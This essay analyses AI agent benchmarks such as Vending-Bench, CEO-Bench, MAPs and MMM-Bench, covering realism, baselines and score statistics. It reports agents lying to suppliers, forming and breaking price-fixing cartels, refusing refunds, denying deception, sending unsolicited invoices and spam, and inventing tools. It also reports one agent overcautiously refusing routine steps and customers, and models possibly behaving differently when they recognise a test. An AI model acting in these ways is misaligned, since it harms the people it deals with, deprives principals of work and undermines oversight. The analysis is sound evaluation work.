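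Some of these successes also avoided the spatial problem. Agents often carried materials by hand and stored them in chests when they should have built belts. The chests in the gear example held 351 plates each, enough to supply the assembling machine for almost eleven minutes. An agent could therefore pass the one-minute test without connecting the mine to the machine. The project's developers point out that a higher target rate would make carrying by hand impractical.

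Failures also have mixed causes. About 23% of Claude Opus 4.1's steps produced an error, nearly always because the model was wrong about the state of the game, such as where something was. GPT-5's error rate was 25%, but roughly a fifth of its errors were invalid Python. These coding errors would lower GPT-5's score even if its spatial reasoning were perfect.

The May 2025 release added images of the factory. *Multi-Agent Factorio*, which describes the release, reports from informal observation that here, too, models gained little from the images because their vision wasn't good enough at the time.

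### Floor plans

*Blueprint-Bench* (Petersson, Backlund and colleagues, 2025), from Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, asked models to turn photographs of an apartment into a floor plan. Most did no better than a random baseline. The current version, *Blueprint-Bench 2*, tests only agents. Each agent works through 50 apartments, with about 20 photographs of each, and can keep notes from one apartment to the next.

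A program converts the agent's floor plan into a graph, in which the rooms are points and a line joins two rooms that connect. It compares this graph with the correct one, along with the number of rooms and doors and a few other features. Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2* explains that the published score is rescaled. If $x$ is the raw score, $x_0$ the score of the random baseline and 1 a perfect raw score, the rescaled score is

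$$s = \max\left(0,\ \frac{x - x_0}{1 - x_0}\right).$$

The comparison ignores rotation and reflection, so a mirror image of the correct plan gets full marks, although a robot following it would turn left where it should turn right. The score mainly measures whether the agent knows which rooms connect, and much less whether it knows how far apart things are.

By late October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had scored 0.586, the same as the human baseline. Gemini 4 Argon was second with 0.544, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The tie is approximate because the human baseline covers only some of the apartments. Models went from roughly random to roughly human performance in 13 months, though the two versions of the benchmark aren't strictly comparable. Given such fast improvement, the MAPs and Factorio results with images, which come from 2025 models, are probably out of date.

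Progress on other spatial tests is uneven. MindCube tests whether a model can work out from a few photographs what a scene would look like from another position. People answer about 95% of a sample of its questions correctly, and Epoch AI describes the leading models as far below that. By contrast, nine of the sixteen models in Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs* made no mistakes on questions about how objects relate and connect.

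None of these three tests involves spatial planning. The agent in Blueprint-Bench 2 draws a map but never has to use it to navigate or decide where to put something.

### Passing the butter

Robots have to act on what they know about a building. Many current robots use a language model to decide what to do and a second model to turn the decisions into movements. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested the language model alone by putting it in charge of a simple robot vacuum cleaner. The robot had to find a block of butter in an office, recognise it, locate the person who wanted it, deliver it, wait for confirmation and return to its dock. The six models tested included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to eWeek's *Glimpse Into the Chaotic Mind of an AI-Powered Vacuum*.

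The best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. Andon Labs explains in *LLM robots can't pass butter* that the people sat at a computer and controlled the robot the same way the models did, so the robot's physical limits can't account for the gap. The models had the most trouble with multi-step spatial planning and with social understanding, such as waiting until the person had taken the butter. A low total score can therefore result from poor social understanding as well as poor navigation. These scores are from October 2025, and all six models have since had successors.

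A later experiment with robot dogs shows that an agent can plan the right position for a robot and still fail at the movement that follows. Anthropic had Claude write programs to bring a beach ball back to the robot's starting point. Claude got the robot behind the ball, facing the right way, but couldn't control the push precisely. People steering by hand could do it with some practice, because they saw at once when the ball was going off course and corrected for it.

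### Should a planning benchmark include space?

Many planning problems are spatial. A shop's revenue depends on which street it is on, a warehouse's costs depend on where the fast-selling goods are kept, and a delivery company's costs depend on its routes. A benchmark that doesn't model space can't test whether an agent would handle such decisions well. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, the storeroom is on Mission Street in San Francisco and the machine is on Bay Street, but the agent never has to plan the trip between them.

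The drawback is that weak spatial ability can hide good planning. Suppose a park's value is the value of the agent's investment plan multiplied by the share that the layout lets the agent realise. One agent has a plan worth \$100,000 but places its rides so badly that it realises only 40%. Another has a plan worth \$50,000 and realises 90%, so the weaker planner wins by \$45,000 to \$40,000. If a placement rule let both realise 80%, the better planner would win by \$80,000 to \$40,000.

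Scores from Andon Labs' benchmarks suggest that a model can be good at one of the two abilities without being as good at the other. Eight of the ten models with the highest balances on Vending-Bench 2 are also among the 34 models on Blueprint-Bench 2.

| Model | Rank on Blueprint-Bench 2 | Average balance on Vending-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | \$9,235 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | \$15,515 |
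| GPT-6 Sol | 9 | \$14,428 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | \$9,619 |
| Grok 4.6 | 13 | \$9,047 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15 | \$10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 19 | \$11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 25 | \$10,937 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is zero across the eight models. That is a small sample, and choosing models from the top of one list weakens any correlation, so the two scores probably rise together over all models. But a benchmark that combined the two tasks could easily rank Claude Opus 4.7 below Opus 5.5, even though Opus 4.7 makes more money from a vending machine.

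Details other than space can also spoil a good decision. For example, choosing a sensible ride does no good if the agent then sets the ticket price to zero. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues trained two small neural networks to play MAPs by trial and error. One had to fill in every detail of each action and reached 0.50% of the human figure on the easy setting. The other received a simpler description of the park and left some of the details to fixed rules. It reached 7.83%, almost as much as GPT-5.

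A general planning benchmark can include spatial decisions if it also offers a version in which a competent routine chooses the positions. That version allows a fairer comparison of the agents' other decisions, and the difference between an agent's scores on the two versions estimates how much it loses through its own placement. The routine has to be good, because an agent that places buildings better than the routine would score lower with it. The version with the routine is also the more realistic test for an agent that will work with mapping software.

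## How well simulated tasks match real ones

Researchers can mean three things when they call a benchmark realistic. The task may look like real work, with emails to answer, stock to order and a bank balance to check. Its causes and effects may resemble real ones, so that a price rise drives away about as many customers as it would in a real shop. Or scores on it may predict how well agents do the real job. Evidence for one of these claims isn't evidence for the others. For example, Chen and colleagues write that an agent in CEO-Bench is "facing the same challenges as a human CEO". They support this mainly with the simulator's tools and mechanisms, some of which come from economics, and not with results from real companies.

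### Appearance, causes and prediction

The drinks stand could be turned into an abstract puzzle with the same causes and effects. The player chooses a number of blue tokens and loses one point for each. The game then draws 20, 40 or 60 at random, and the player gains four points for every token up to that number. The best choice is 60, just as it was for bottles that cost \$1 and sold for \$4. Conversely, a simulated online shop could look exactly like a real one but have customers who ignore prices. An agent would earn more there by charging more, but raising prices without limit would ruin a real shop.

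A task's appearance can still affect the score. A language model's training data includes the fact that hot weather increases drink sales but includes nothing about blue tokens, so the model starts the drinks version with useful information.

To check whether simulated scores predict real results, a researcher has to run the same agents on both simulated and real tasks. A benchmark could predict how the agents rank on real tasks without predicting how well each one will do. Even testing the ranking takes more than a handful of agents, because two rankings of three agents match by chance one time in six.

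| | Vending-Bench 2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like real work | Yes: wholesalers, emails, stock, a bank account | No: coloured cells on a grid |
| Realistic causes and effects | Partly: price, weather, weekday and season affect sales, but misconduct mostly has no penalty | Very little: the agent has to discover the rules, but they are compact and involve no chance |
| Predicts real results | Some evidence for vending machines, little for other businesses | Unknown |

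An abstract puzzle could predict business results if both depended on the same general ability, but comparisons with simulated businesses give mixed evidence. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that in July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Opus 5 also earned more on Vending-Bench 2, a simulated business, but only by 16%. GPT-5.6 Sol finished slightly ahead when the two models ran competing vending machines. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra held the record on both ARC-AGI-3 and Vending-Bench 2.

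### Suppliers and customers who can read

An agent running a simulated business needs customers, suppliers and other parties to deal with. In CEO-Bench, these mostly follow explicit rules, so customers weigh quality against price and ignore promises. In Vending-Bench, a language model plays the suppliers. Chen and colleagues chose rules for CEO-Bench partly because they think a supplier played by a language model can reward an agent for unrealistic promises.

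A small model of a wholesaler shows how this could happen. Suppose the wholesaler accepts a price $p$ per can if

$$(p - c)(q + \theta q') \ge m,$$

where $c$ is what a can costs the wholesaler, $q$ the number of cans in the order, $q'$ the number the buyer promises to order later, and $m$ the least profit the wholesaler will accept. The trust $\theta$ is the share of the promised cans that the wholesaler expects to sell.

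With $c$ at \$0.90 and $m$ at \$30, a buyer who orders 100 cans and promises no further orders pays at least \$1.20 a can. If the buyer promises to take another 200 next month, the lowest price falls to \$1.00 if the wholesaler fully trusts the promise ($\theta = 1$) and \$1.05 if it half trusts it ($\theta = 0.5$). A sensible wholesaler lowers $\theta$ each time the buyer breaks a promise. A language model that accepts the promise in every new email in effect keeps $\theta$ at 1, so the agent can keep promising large orders without ever placing them.

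False statements can work in the same way. In one run that Andon Labs describes, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying \$1.35 for a soda. Its supplier refused to lower the price to \$1.00. Claude then falsely told a new supplier that it was paying \$1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. On 3,000 cans a year, the lie would save \$1,050, more than four times the difference between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 on the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard.

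Still, some real wholesalers would also match a false quote, while others would ask to see it. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the simulated suppliers' replies with those of real wholesalers, which researchers would need to find out whether the simulated ones are too gullible.

There is also a good case for using language models as counterparts. Much of business consists of persuading people, and a rule can respond only to the moves its designers thought of. If an agent offers to pay in advance, or to take dented cans at a discount, a language model can give a sensible answer even if nobody planned for the offer. A supplier played by a language model can also try to deceive the agent, for instance by advertising one product and then trying to sell another. A purely rule-driven test would not have revealed Opus 5.5's willingness to lie, because the model would have had no reason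 to give a made-up quote to a supplier that considers only price and quantity.

A seed can exactly reproduce the rule-based parts of a simulation, whereas a language model playing a supplier may answer the same email differently each time. Replacing that model also changes the benchmark. But an agent that knows the rules can exploit them, and Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the form of Vending-Bench's demand equation from the published paper.

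A simulator could use a language model to read and write the emails, and ordinary code to set the lowest acceptable price, record promises and reduce $\theta$ when the agent broke one. The agent could gain by making a good offer, but would lose money if it repeatedly made promises it didn't keep.

### Vending machines in real offices

The best evidence on whether simulated results predict real ones comes from Andon Labs, which has put agents in charge of both simulated and real vending machines. In Project Vend, the company installed a machine in Anthropic's office and had an AI run it. The first agent gave goods away, turned down good deals and hallucinated that it had a body, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026).

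By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. Its *Safety Report* (2025) says the machines had used six language models, served more than 500 users and made over \$14,000 in sales. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though the company's staff regularly stepped in to help. In the simulation six months earlier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than quadrupled its starting money on average and beaten the only human participant. That result would have been a far too optimistic forecast of real performance, even for newer models.

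The main reason seems to be that real customers could talk to the agent. They requested products and discounts over Slack, and the agents tended to agree. In one case, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 announced a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost \$1, including special orders, and agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also sold another customer \$50,000 of store credit for \$1,000. The agent estimated that the goods it had promised would cost about \$493,000, against revenue of \$40. It cancelled the orders after someone asked whether the offer was affordable.

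The original Vending-Bench calculates drink sales with an equation, and customers can't ask for a lower price, so an agent that would give in to every request loses nothing. The simulator modelled the effects of price and weather fairly realistically but left out requests for discounts, which did the most damage in the real offices.

However, these real customers may not have been typical. Employees of AI companies enjoy tricking chatbots, and most machines faced several attempts a day. Customers at a railway station would probably have made fewer requests for things like a Cybertruck. Andon Labs accepted this loss of realism because the attempts also tested the agents' safety.

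Results improved with newer models. By the end of 2025, the best could run a real vending machine at a profit, technews reports. Scores on the simulation had also risen, but this is weak evidence that the simulation predicts real performance, because scores on almost any test of general ability would have risen over the same months. The real results may also have improved because the agents had better tools or because customers tired of asking for free goods.

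Agents have run a vending machine at a profit but lost money on other businesses. In April 2026, Andon Labs gave agents a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm to run. Both were still losing money in September, partly because of high rent and wages for human staff. The simulated vending machine's only fixed cost is \$2 a day.

Andon Labs added dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands to Vending-Bench 2 after seeing what happened with its real vending machines in offices. These additions make the simulation's causes and effects more realistic, but testing whether the scores now predict real profits better requires new data.

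### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Make Me a Million-Bench, or MMM-Bench, uses real businesses instead of a simulator. On November 30, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with \$1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that every business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, a browser and email. The agents couldn't contact strangers to sell to them. They had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours and sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

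All fifteen businesses had lost money when the test ended 77 hours later. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists each business's sales and losses. Adding the revenue that Faisal reports gives a rough estimate of what each model spent.

| Model | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss | Sales | Revenue | Spending per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | \$89 | \$18, \$254 | 0 | \$0 | \$89 |
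| Claude Fable 5.2 | \$203 | \$95, \$503 | 11 | \$698 | \$342 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | \$256 | \$130, \$311 | 1 | \$128 | \$282 |

GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss because it spent the least. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times. It also turned customers away because it read the delivery rule too strictly. An agent that did nothing would have kept its \$1,000 and beaten all fifteen businesses, so the profit ranking mainly reflects how reluctant each model was to spend.

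Claude Fable 5.2 did nearly all the selling. Its most expensive failure, a same-day printing service for funeral programmes, made two sales for \$338 but lost \$503 overall. Permit reports for builders brought in \$316. All the sales came through Google advertisements, and 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At the typical rate, Fable would have taken in about \$1,640, slightly less than the \$1,710 it spent. Better web pages or better-aimed advertisements might have brought it close to breaking even.

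Fable lost \$113 more per business than Astra on average, but this difference could be due to chance, because its standard error is about \$88 with only five businesses per model. Neon lost \$167 more per business than Astra, about three times the standard error of that difference, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

A 77-hour test can show whether an agent can set up a business, take a payment and deliver the product. It can also show how the agent treats strangers and whether advertising pays for itself immediately. But it is too short to show whether customers come back, whether a reputation grows or whether the agent would learn from a bad first month. In CEO-Bench, Claude Fable 5's best company had lost more than a third of its money by day 30 but went on to make \$12.6 million.

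Even a workable business could easily have sold nothing in this time. If a business makes one sale every two days on average, and sales arrive at random, the chance of none in 77 hours is

$$e^{-77/48} \approx 20\%.$$

A lack of sales at one such business is weak evidence that its idea was bad. Ten of Astra and Neon's businesses made only one sale between them, which is stronger evidence that they were selling well below that rate. The starting date is another difficulty, because the Monday after Thanksgiving is one of the busiest days of the year for online shops and not a typical time to advertise.

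A separate experiment with real money had a similar result. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave each of seven models \$300 and a computer and told them to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. They made nothing, apart from \$5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. One model was idle for more than 40 hours in a row. The agents spent about \$360 of their money, and running the models cost around \$2,800.

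Neither MMM-Bench nor Vending-Bench 2 subtracts such fees from the score, though a real owner would have to pay them. They matter less in Vending-Bench 2, where GPT-6 Astra's simulated year costs \$810 in fees, according to Andon Labs, and ends with a balance of more than \$15,000.

These tests can't show whether simulated scores predict real ones. In Bottleneck Labs' experiment, seven models earned no revenue, so they can't be ranked by how well they sell. In MMM-Bench, the model that sold the most had ranked only twelfth on Vending-Bench 2 in November. That is a poor sign for the simulation, but selling a new service to strangers online is a different job from stocking a machine on a busy street. A fair test would run many models on real vending machines for several months.

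### Price-fixing and refunds in Vending-Bench Arena

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but each agent has its own score. They know their rivals are AI models, but not which model runs which machine, because the agents have human names.

In July 2026, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), all the models were buying drinks at \$1.50 a bottle when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below \$2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to \$2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, according to Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, Sol complained to the management and asked for its rival to be fined or disqualified. The management never intervened in any game and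 answered every report with the same automatic message.

If three machines share 300 sales equally at \$2.15, each owner makes a profit of 100 × \$0.65 = \$65. If all the customers go to a machine that charges a cent less, its owner makes 300 × \$0.64 = \$192. But real tourists rarely choose a machine to save one cent. If the Arena's customers do, as the collapse in Opus 5's sales suggests, the simulation makes betraying the other owners by undercutting them much more profitable than it would be on a real street.

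Over the full set of games, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Opus 5 at one point identified price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and dividing up products. It paid customers \$8.54 in refunds over six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid \$655 and still won.

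TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports final balances of about \$7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, \$7,000 for Opus 5 and \$3,200 for Kimi K3. If Sol's refunds cover the same six games, they cost it about \$109 a game, or 1.5% of its final balance, so Opus 5 gained very little by refusing refunds.

Several Claude models have misbehaved in these simulations. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of water to \$3, Futurism reports. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than its predecessors and showed none of their deception, but earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called the next Claude model, released in June, a step back towards the earlier models.

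Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see, or if the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose. This keeps ordinary memory errors from being counted as lies.

| Model | Price-fixing | Lies to suppliers | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Paid none |
| Claude Opus 5 | In all six Arena games | Yes | \$8.54 over six games |
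| Claude Opus 5.5 | No, rejected it about thirty times | Yes | Refused |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | No | Paid all |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Proposed a price floor, then broke it | None seen | \$655 |
| Grok 4.7 | No | Yes | Refused most |

A model that avoids one type of misconduct may still commit another. GPT-5.5 dealt honestly with suppliers and customers but joined cartels, while Opus 5.5 rejected cartels but lied to suppliers. A test for price-fixing alone would have made Opus 5.5 look better behaved than GPT-5.5.

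Lying isn't necessary for a high score. GPT-6 Astra led the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard without lying, and GPT-5.5 earned more in the Arena than Opus 4.7. GPT-6 Sol, the first GPT model that Andon Labs saw lie to suppliers, earned slightly less than Astra. These comparisons don't show that honesty raises earnings, because the models differ in many other ways. To measure what a model gains from misconduct, Andon Labs could rerun the same model with price agreements and false quotes blocked.

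### Harms that a bank balance doesn't count

A profit score measures only the agent's own money. The agent has to maximise its expected final balance, and damage to customers, suppliers and rivals doesn't count. An agent that leaves a \$2 refund unpaid even scores \$2 higher than if it had paid.

A real business would bear some of the harm from ignoring refund requests. If one in five ignored customers disputed a \$2 payment with the bank, and each dispute cost the business that \$2 plus a \$15 fee, ignoring a request would cost \$3.40 on average, compared with \$2 for refunding it. TechRepublic reports that in one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because it saw no clear penalty. Its conduct was partly a response to this unrealistic feature of the simulation.

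Adding fines and disputes would make cause and effect more realistic, but the score would still leave out harm that nobody in the simulation detects. Benchmark designers can report such harm separately or disqualify any run that breaks stated rules. They could also subtract it from the balance, but would then have to set a dollar value on harms such as lying.

The same problem arises with real money. In Bottleneck Labs' experiment, Qwen 3.8 sent strangers 50 invoices, totalling \$12,350, for work they hadn't ordered. Grok 4.5 collected email addresses from a public thread for job seekers and sent them so many advertisements that one recipient complained publicly. The researchers stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices. If one stranger had paid Qwen's largest invoice, \$599, Qwen would have had by far the best result of the seven agents.

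### The prompt and the simulation as explanations

Some people object that the models only followed the prompt. The Vending-Bench 2 prompt makes the bank balance the only measure of success, and an online discussion of the results quotes an even stronger instruction, to "do whatever it takes". An agent could reasonably take this as permission to bargain hard, and perhaps to bluff.

The prompt can't fully explain Opus 5's misconduct, because other models with the same goal paid refunds or refused to fix prices. Employers also tell sales staff to maximise revenue without meaning that they should break the law. But the results depend on the instruction. TechRepublic cites another benchmark, on how AI managers treat other AIs, in which an explicit ban on coercion reduced the worst behaviour in all the models tested. A useful ablation would add a sentence to the Vending-Bench prompt telling the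 agent to obey the law and honour valid refund requests. If Opus 5 then behaved well, the original results would mainly show the risk of careless instructions, but they would be much more worrying if it still behaved badly.

The other objection is that the models may know they are in a simulation. People who lie in a board game aren't dishonest, and a model that recognises a simulation may treat its suppliers as part of a game. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 as a test. Opus 5 knew that the rivals it deceived were AI models, though the unpaid refunds were owed to simulated people.

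This objection weakens the inference from the Arena to real businesses, because a model may behave worse in a game than it would towards people, or better if it suspects that someone is checking its honesty. TechFeed notes that Anthropic had just described Opus 5 as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. This finding and the Arena's can both be correct if the model behaves differently in different tests, but then neither reliably predicts what it would do in a real shop.

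There is some evidence from real businesses that models also misbehave outside simulations. Qwen's invoices and Grok's emails reached real people. In one of the real offices in 2025, GPT-5 claimed to have a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts and invented technical details when an employee questioned it. In MMM-Bench, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered false birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't have, according to Faisal. These were other models with other instructions, so none of this shows that Opus 5 would form a cartel with real competitors.

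Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false birth date in MMM-Bench, calling it "a false statement about identity". Andon Labs had called its predecessor, Fable 5, a step back because it behaved badly in the simulations. Anthropic may have improved the model, or Fable 5.2 may take more care when the consequences are real. To help tell these explanations apart, researchers could also run Fable 5.2 in the Arena and compare the games in which it mentions being tested with those in which it doesn't.

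## Comparing scores across runs, baselines and harnesses

Even in a perfectly realistic simulation, scores on an open-ended objective would be hard to interpret because they have no fixed maximum, unlike scores on a satisfaction task, which range from 0% to 100%. GPT-6 Astra averaged \$15,515 on Vending-Bench 2, but that number alone doesn't show whether a competent owner would have made \$10,000 or \$100,000. Readers need another figure for the same environment to compare it with.

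### Four reference points

Benchmark designers have compared agents' scores with human play, rule-based baselines, estimates of what a good strategy would earn, and upper bounds. The same score can look strong against one of these and weak against another.

| Result | Reference point | Share of it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on MAPs, easy | Human figure | 9% |
| GPT-6 Astra on Vending-Bench 2, \$15,515 | Estimated good strategy, \$63,000 | 25% |
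| Claude Fable 5's best run on CEO-Bench, \$12.63 million | Rule-based baseline, \$15.76 million | 80% |
| The same run | Upper bound, \$2.2 billion | 0.6% |

Fable 5 seems to have nearly mastered running the simulated company when its score is compared with the baseline, but to have made little progress when the comparison is with the upper bound.

### Which humans, and under what conditions

The human score in MAPs comes from players who had unlimited retries, a practice mode and access to one another's strategies. GPT-5 started every game with only the manual and could see only the five most recent days. GPT-5's 8.80% therefore reflects the players' practice and memory as well as their ability.

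Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues are open about this and want the figure to show how far AI has to go, which it does well enough. But they also state in their abstract that experts outperform the models by 11.4 times on easy, and most readers will take this as a comparison under equal conditions. Nobody can tell from the ratio whether a person with the manual and a single attempt would beat GPT-5. Each player's first game on a board would be a much better guide, if the leaderboard has kept it.

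A percentage can also make a gap look bigger than it is when money compounds. If the best players' parks doubled in value every five days, a park worth 8.8% of theirs would be three and a half doublings behind, or about two and a half weeks.

EBR-bench's comparison is fairer because Epoch AI gave its human participants the same ten playthroughs as the models and almost the same information. Such studies are rare partly because they are expensive. At the rate Epoch AI paid, its 15 participants could have cost up to \$27,000 before bonuses.

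Scores measured against a human baseline also depend on which person sets it. ARC-AGI-3 originally compared agents with the second-best player on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced a switch to the median player, so that one unusually efficient run would no longer define the baseline. If the second-best player needed 10 actions and the median player 20, an agent that took 20 would earn a quarter of the credit under the old rule and all of it under the new one. Scores from before the switch are comparable with later ones only if they have been recalculated under the new rule.

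### A baseline tuned on the test

The rule-based baseline in CEO-Bench earned its \$15.76 million with a simple plan. It charges \$12, \$25 and \$55 for its three subscriptions and concentrates on a single group of customers. Each day it spends \$6,000 on improving the product for that group and, from day 20, \$750 on advertising to it. Once a week it adjusts server capacity by at most one step.

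However, the baseline had two advantages over the models. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of it for the full 500 days, all on seed 42, and kept the best. The models played on the same seed but had no practice runs. The baseline also looks up the best advertising channel in the simulator's table, which the models can't see.

Knowing which channel was best may not have been worth much. There appear to be five channels, since choosing at random would put 20% of the budget into the best one. Splitting \$750 a day evenly among five channels for 30 days would put \$18,000 into the wrong ones, less than 2% of the starting cash. Picking the best of 24 versions after seeing their results could matter much more, because the winner may suit the events of this one simulated market.

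Running the winning version on new seeds would show how much of its profit came from the tuning. Without that test, the baseline shows only that simple decisions could have made \$15.76 million in this market, not that a simple strategy chosen in advance would beat the best models.

### Two calculated figures

Andon Labs worked out its \$63,000 for Vending-Bench 2 on paper. It took the most profitable product that any model had found in the first runs, family-size bags of Doritos, and assumed that a good player could get them at half price. It also assumed that the player could find the best way to stock the machine by analysing the first 60 days of sales. This gave a profit of \$206 a day for the remaining 302 days:

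$$302 \times \$206 = \$62{,}212.$$

With the \$500 starting balance, that makes just under \$63,000.

Epoch AI says the models capture a small fraction of "skilled-human performance", but the human figure is an estimate, not the score of a person who played the game. It also depends heavily on the assumed discount. If a bag normally costs \$3 and sells for \$5, buying it at half price raises the profit from \$2 to \$3.50. Without the discount, the estimate would therefore fall to about \$36,000, and GPT-6 Astra would reach 43% of it instead of 25%.

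An agent could also earn far more than \$63,000, because Andon Labs designed the game without a ceiling. It could sell more valuable goods, such as the tungsten cubes that Andon Labs' real vending machines have sold for \$500, or persuade a supplier to give it goods for free. An agent that passed \$63,000 might therefore be an excellent manager or have learned to trick the language models that play the suppliers.

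CEO-Bench's upper bound starts from a company that wins every customer in all 26 groups, charges the highest price each group will bear and keeps them all. Chen and colleagues estimate its revenue at \$6.69 billion and its costs at \$2.16 billion. They add the initial \$1 million and multiply the result by 0.49, to allow for slow negotiations, gradual growth and customers who leave over unresolved problems:

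$$0.49 \times (\$6{,}690\text{m} + \$1\text{m} - \$2{,}165\text{m}) \approx \$2.2\text{ billion}.$$

No company in the simulator could follow this plan. Product improvements for individual groups would alone cost \$424 million, or about \$850,000 a day over the 500 days, so the starting cash would run out on the second day. The factor of 0.49 is also a rough adjustment. If the same difficulties cut revenue to 49% but left costs unchanged, the answer would be about \$1.1 billion.

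Chen and colleagues call the \$2.2 billion figure an approximate calculation of the room for improvement. It supports their claim that CEO-Bench is far from saturated, since even a tenth of it would be well above every model's result. But expressing a model's result as a percentage of it means very little, because nobody knows how much of that amount a company starting with \$1 million could reach.

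### How much scores vary between runs

On the easy difficulty of MAPs, GPT-5 scored 8.80 ± 8.49% of the human score. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues trained two small neural networks, and the better one scored 7.83 ± 4.33%. Training cost at most about \$4, roughly the cost of having GPT-5 play one easy game.

Each agent played three games on each of three boards. Dividing the dollar results by the human figure for each board gives these means and standard deviations:

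| Board | GPT-5 | Small trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Islands | 6.3 ± 3.4 | 3.5 ± 0.3 |
| Ribs | 12.1 ± 8.4 | 13.2 ± 1.3 |
| Zigzag | 8.0 ± 13.4 | 6.7 ± 0.5 |

These numbers make it possible to check what the overall ± means. If $m_b$ and $s_b$ are the mean and standard deviation on board $b$, and $m$ is the overall mean, then the standard deviation over all nine games is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{2\sum_b s_b^2 + 3\sum_b (m_b - m)^2}{8}}.$$

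The formula gives 8.49 for GPT-5 and 4.33 for the trained agent, exactly the published figures. They therefore describe how much single games vary, not how uncertain the averages are. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$\sqrt{\frac{8.49^2 + 4.33^2}{9}} \approx 3.2,$$

while the difference itself is only 0.97 points, less than a third of that. The results give no reason to think that either agent is better overall.

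If the true difference were 0.97 points, each agent would have to play about 390 games for the difference to reach twice its standard error, and about 760 for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. At \$3.75 a game, GPT-5's 390 games would cost about \$1,450, nearly as much as all the paper's experiments combined. If the true difference were five points, about 30 games each would give the same 80% chance.

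About 91% of the variation in GPT-5's scores is between games on the same board, while 97% of the variation in the trained agent's scores is between boards. On the zigzag board, GPT-5 has the higher average only because it made \$113,000 in one of its three games, while the trained agent reliably made around \$32,000. The trained agent is therefore the better choice for a single game on that board. Playing more games on these three boards would also reveal little about how either agent would do on a fourth.

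Other benchmarks calculate the number after the ± differently. Chen and colleagues report GPT-5.6 Sol's survival time in CEO-Bench as 294 ± 146 days, dividing the sum of squared deviations by three. The method in MAPs divides by two and would give ± 178. On the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra is \$4,333 ahead of Claude Opus 5, with unlabelled margins of \$1,074 and \$2,094. If these are standard deviations over five runs, the lead is about four times its standard error and almost certainly real. If they are already standard errors, the lead is only 1.8 times its standard error and could be due to chance.

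### Average, worst and best runs

GPT-5.6 Sol's three CEO-Bench runs averaged \$3.8 million, over ten times what Qwen 3.7 Max made in its best run. However, Sol went bankrupt in two of those runs, while Qwen never did. Someone who could back a hundred simulated companies at once would care most about the average, which favors Sol, but an owner with only one company might prefer Qwen.

Three runs are far too few to establish a bankruptcy rate. An agent that goes bankrupt half the time will still survive three runs in a row one time in eight. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent's bankruptcy rate is below 10% would take 29 runs with no bankruptcies.

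An agent's worst run shows failures that its average can hide. The original Vending-Bench paper, as quoted by The Decoder, reported that "all models have runs that derail", including those with the best averages. But the worst of thirty runs will usually be worse than the worst of three, so worst runs can be compared fairly only between agents with the same number of runs.

Andon Labs also lets readers switch its leaderboard to the geometric mean, which gives more weight to bad runs. If four runs end with \$12,000 and one with \$1,000, the ordinary average is \$9,800 and the geometric mean is about \$7,300. A single balance of zero makes the geometric mean zero.

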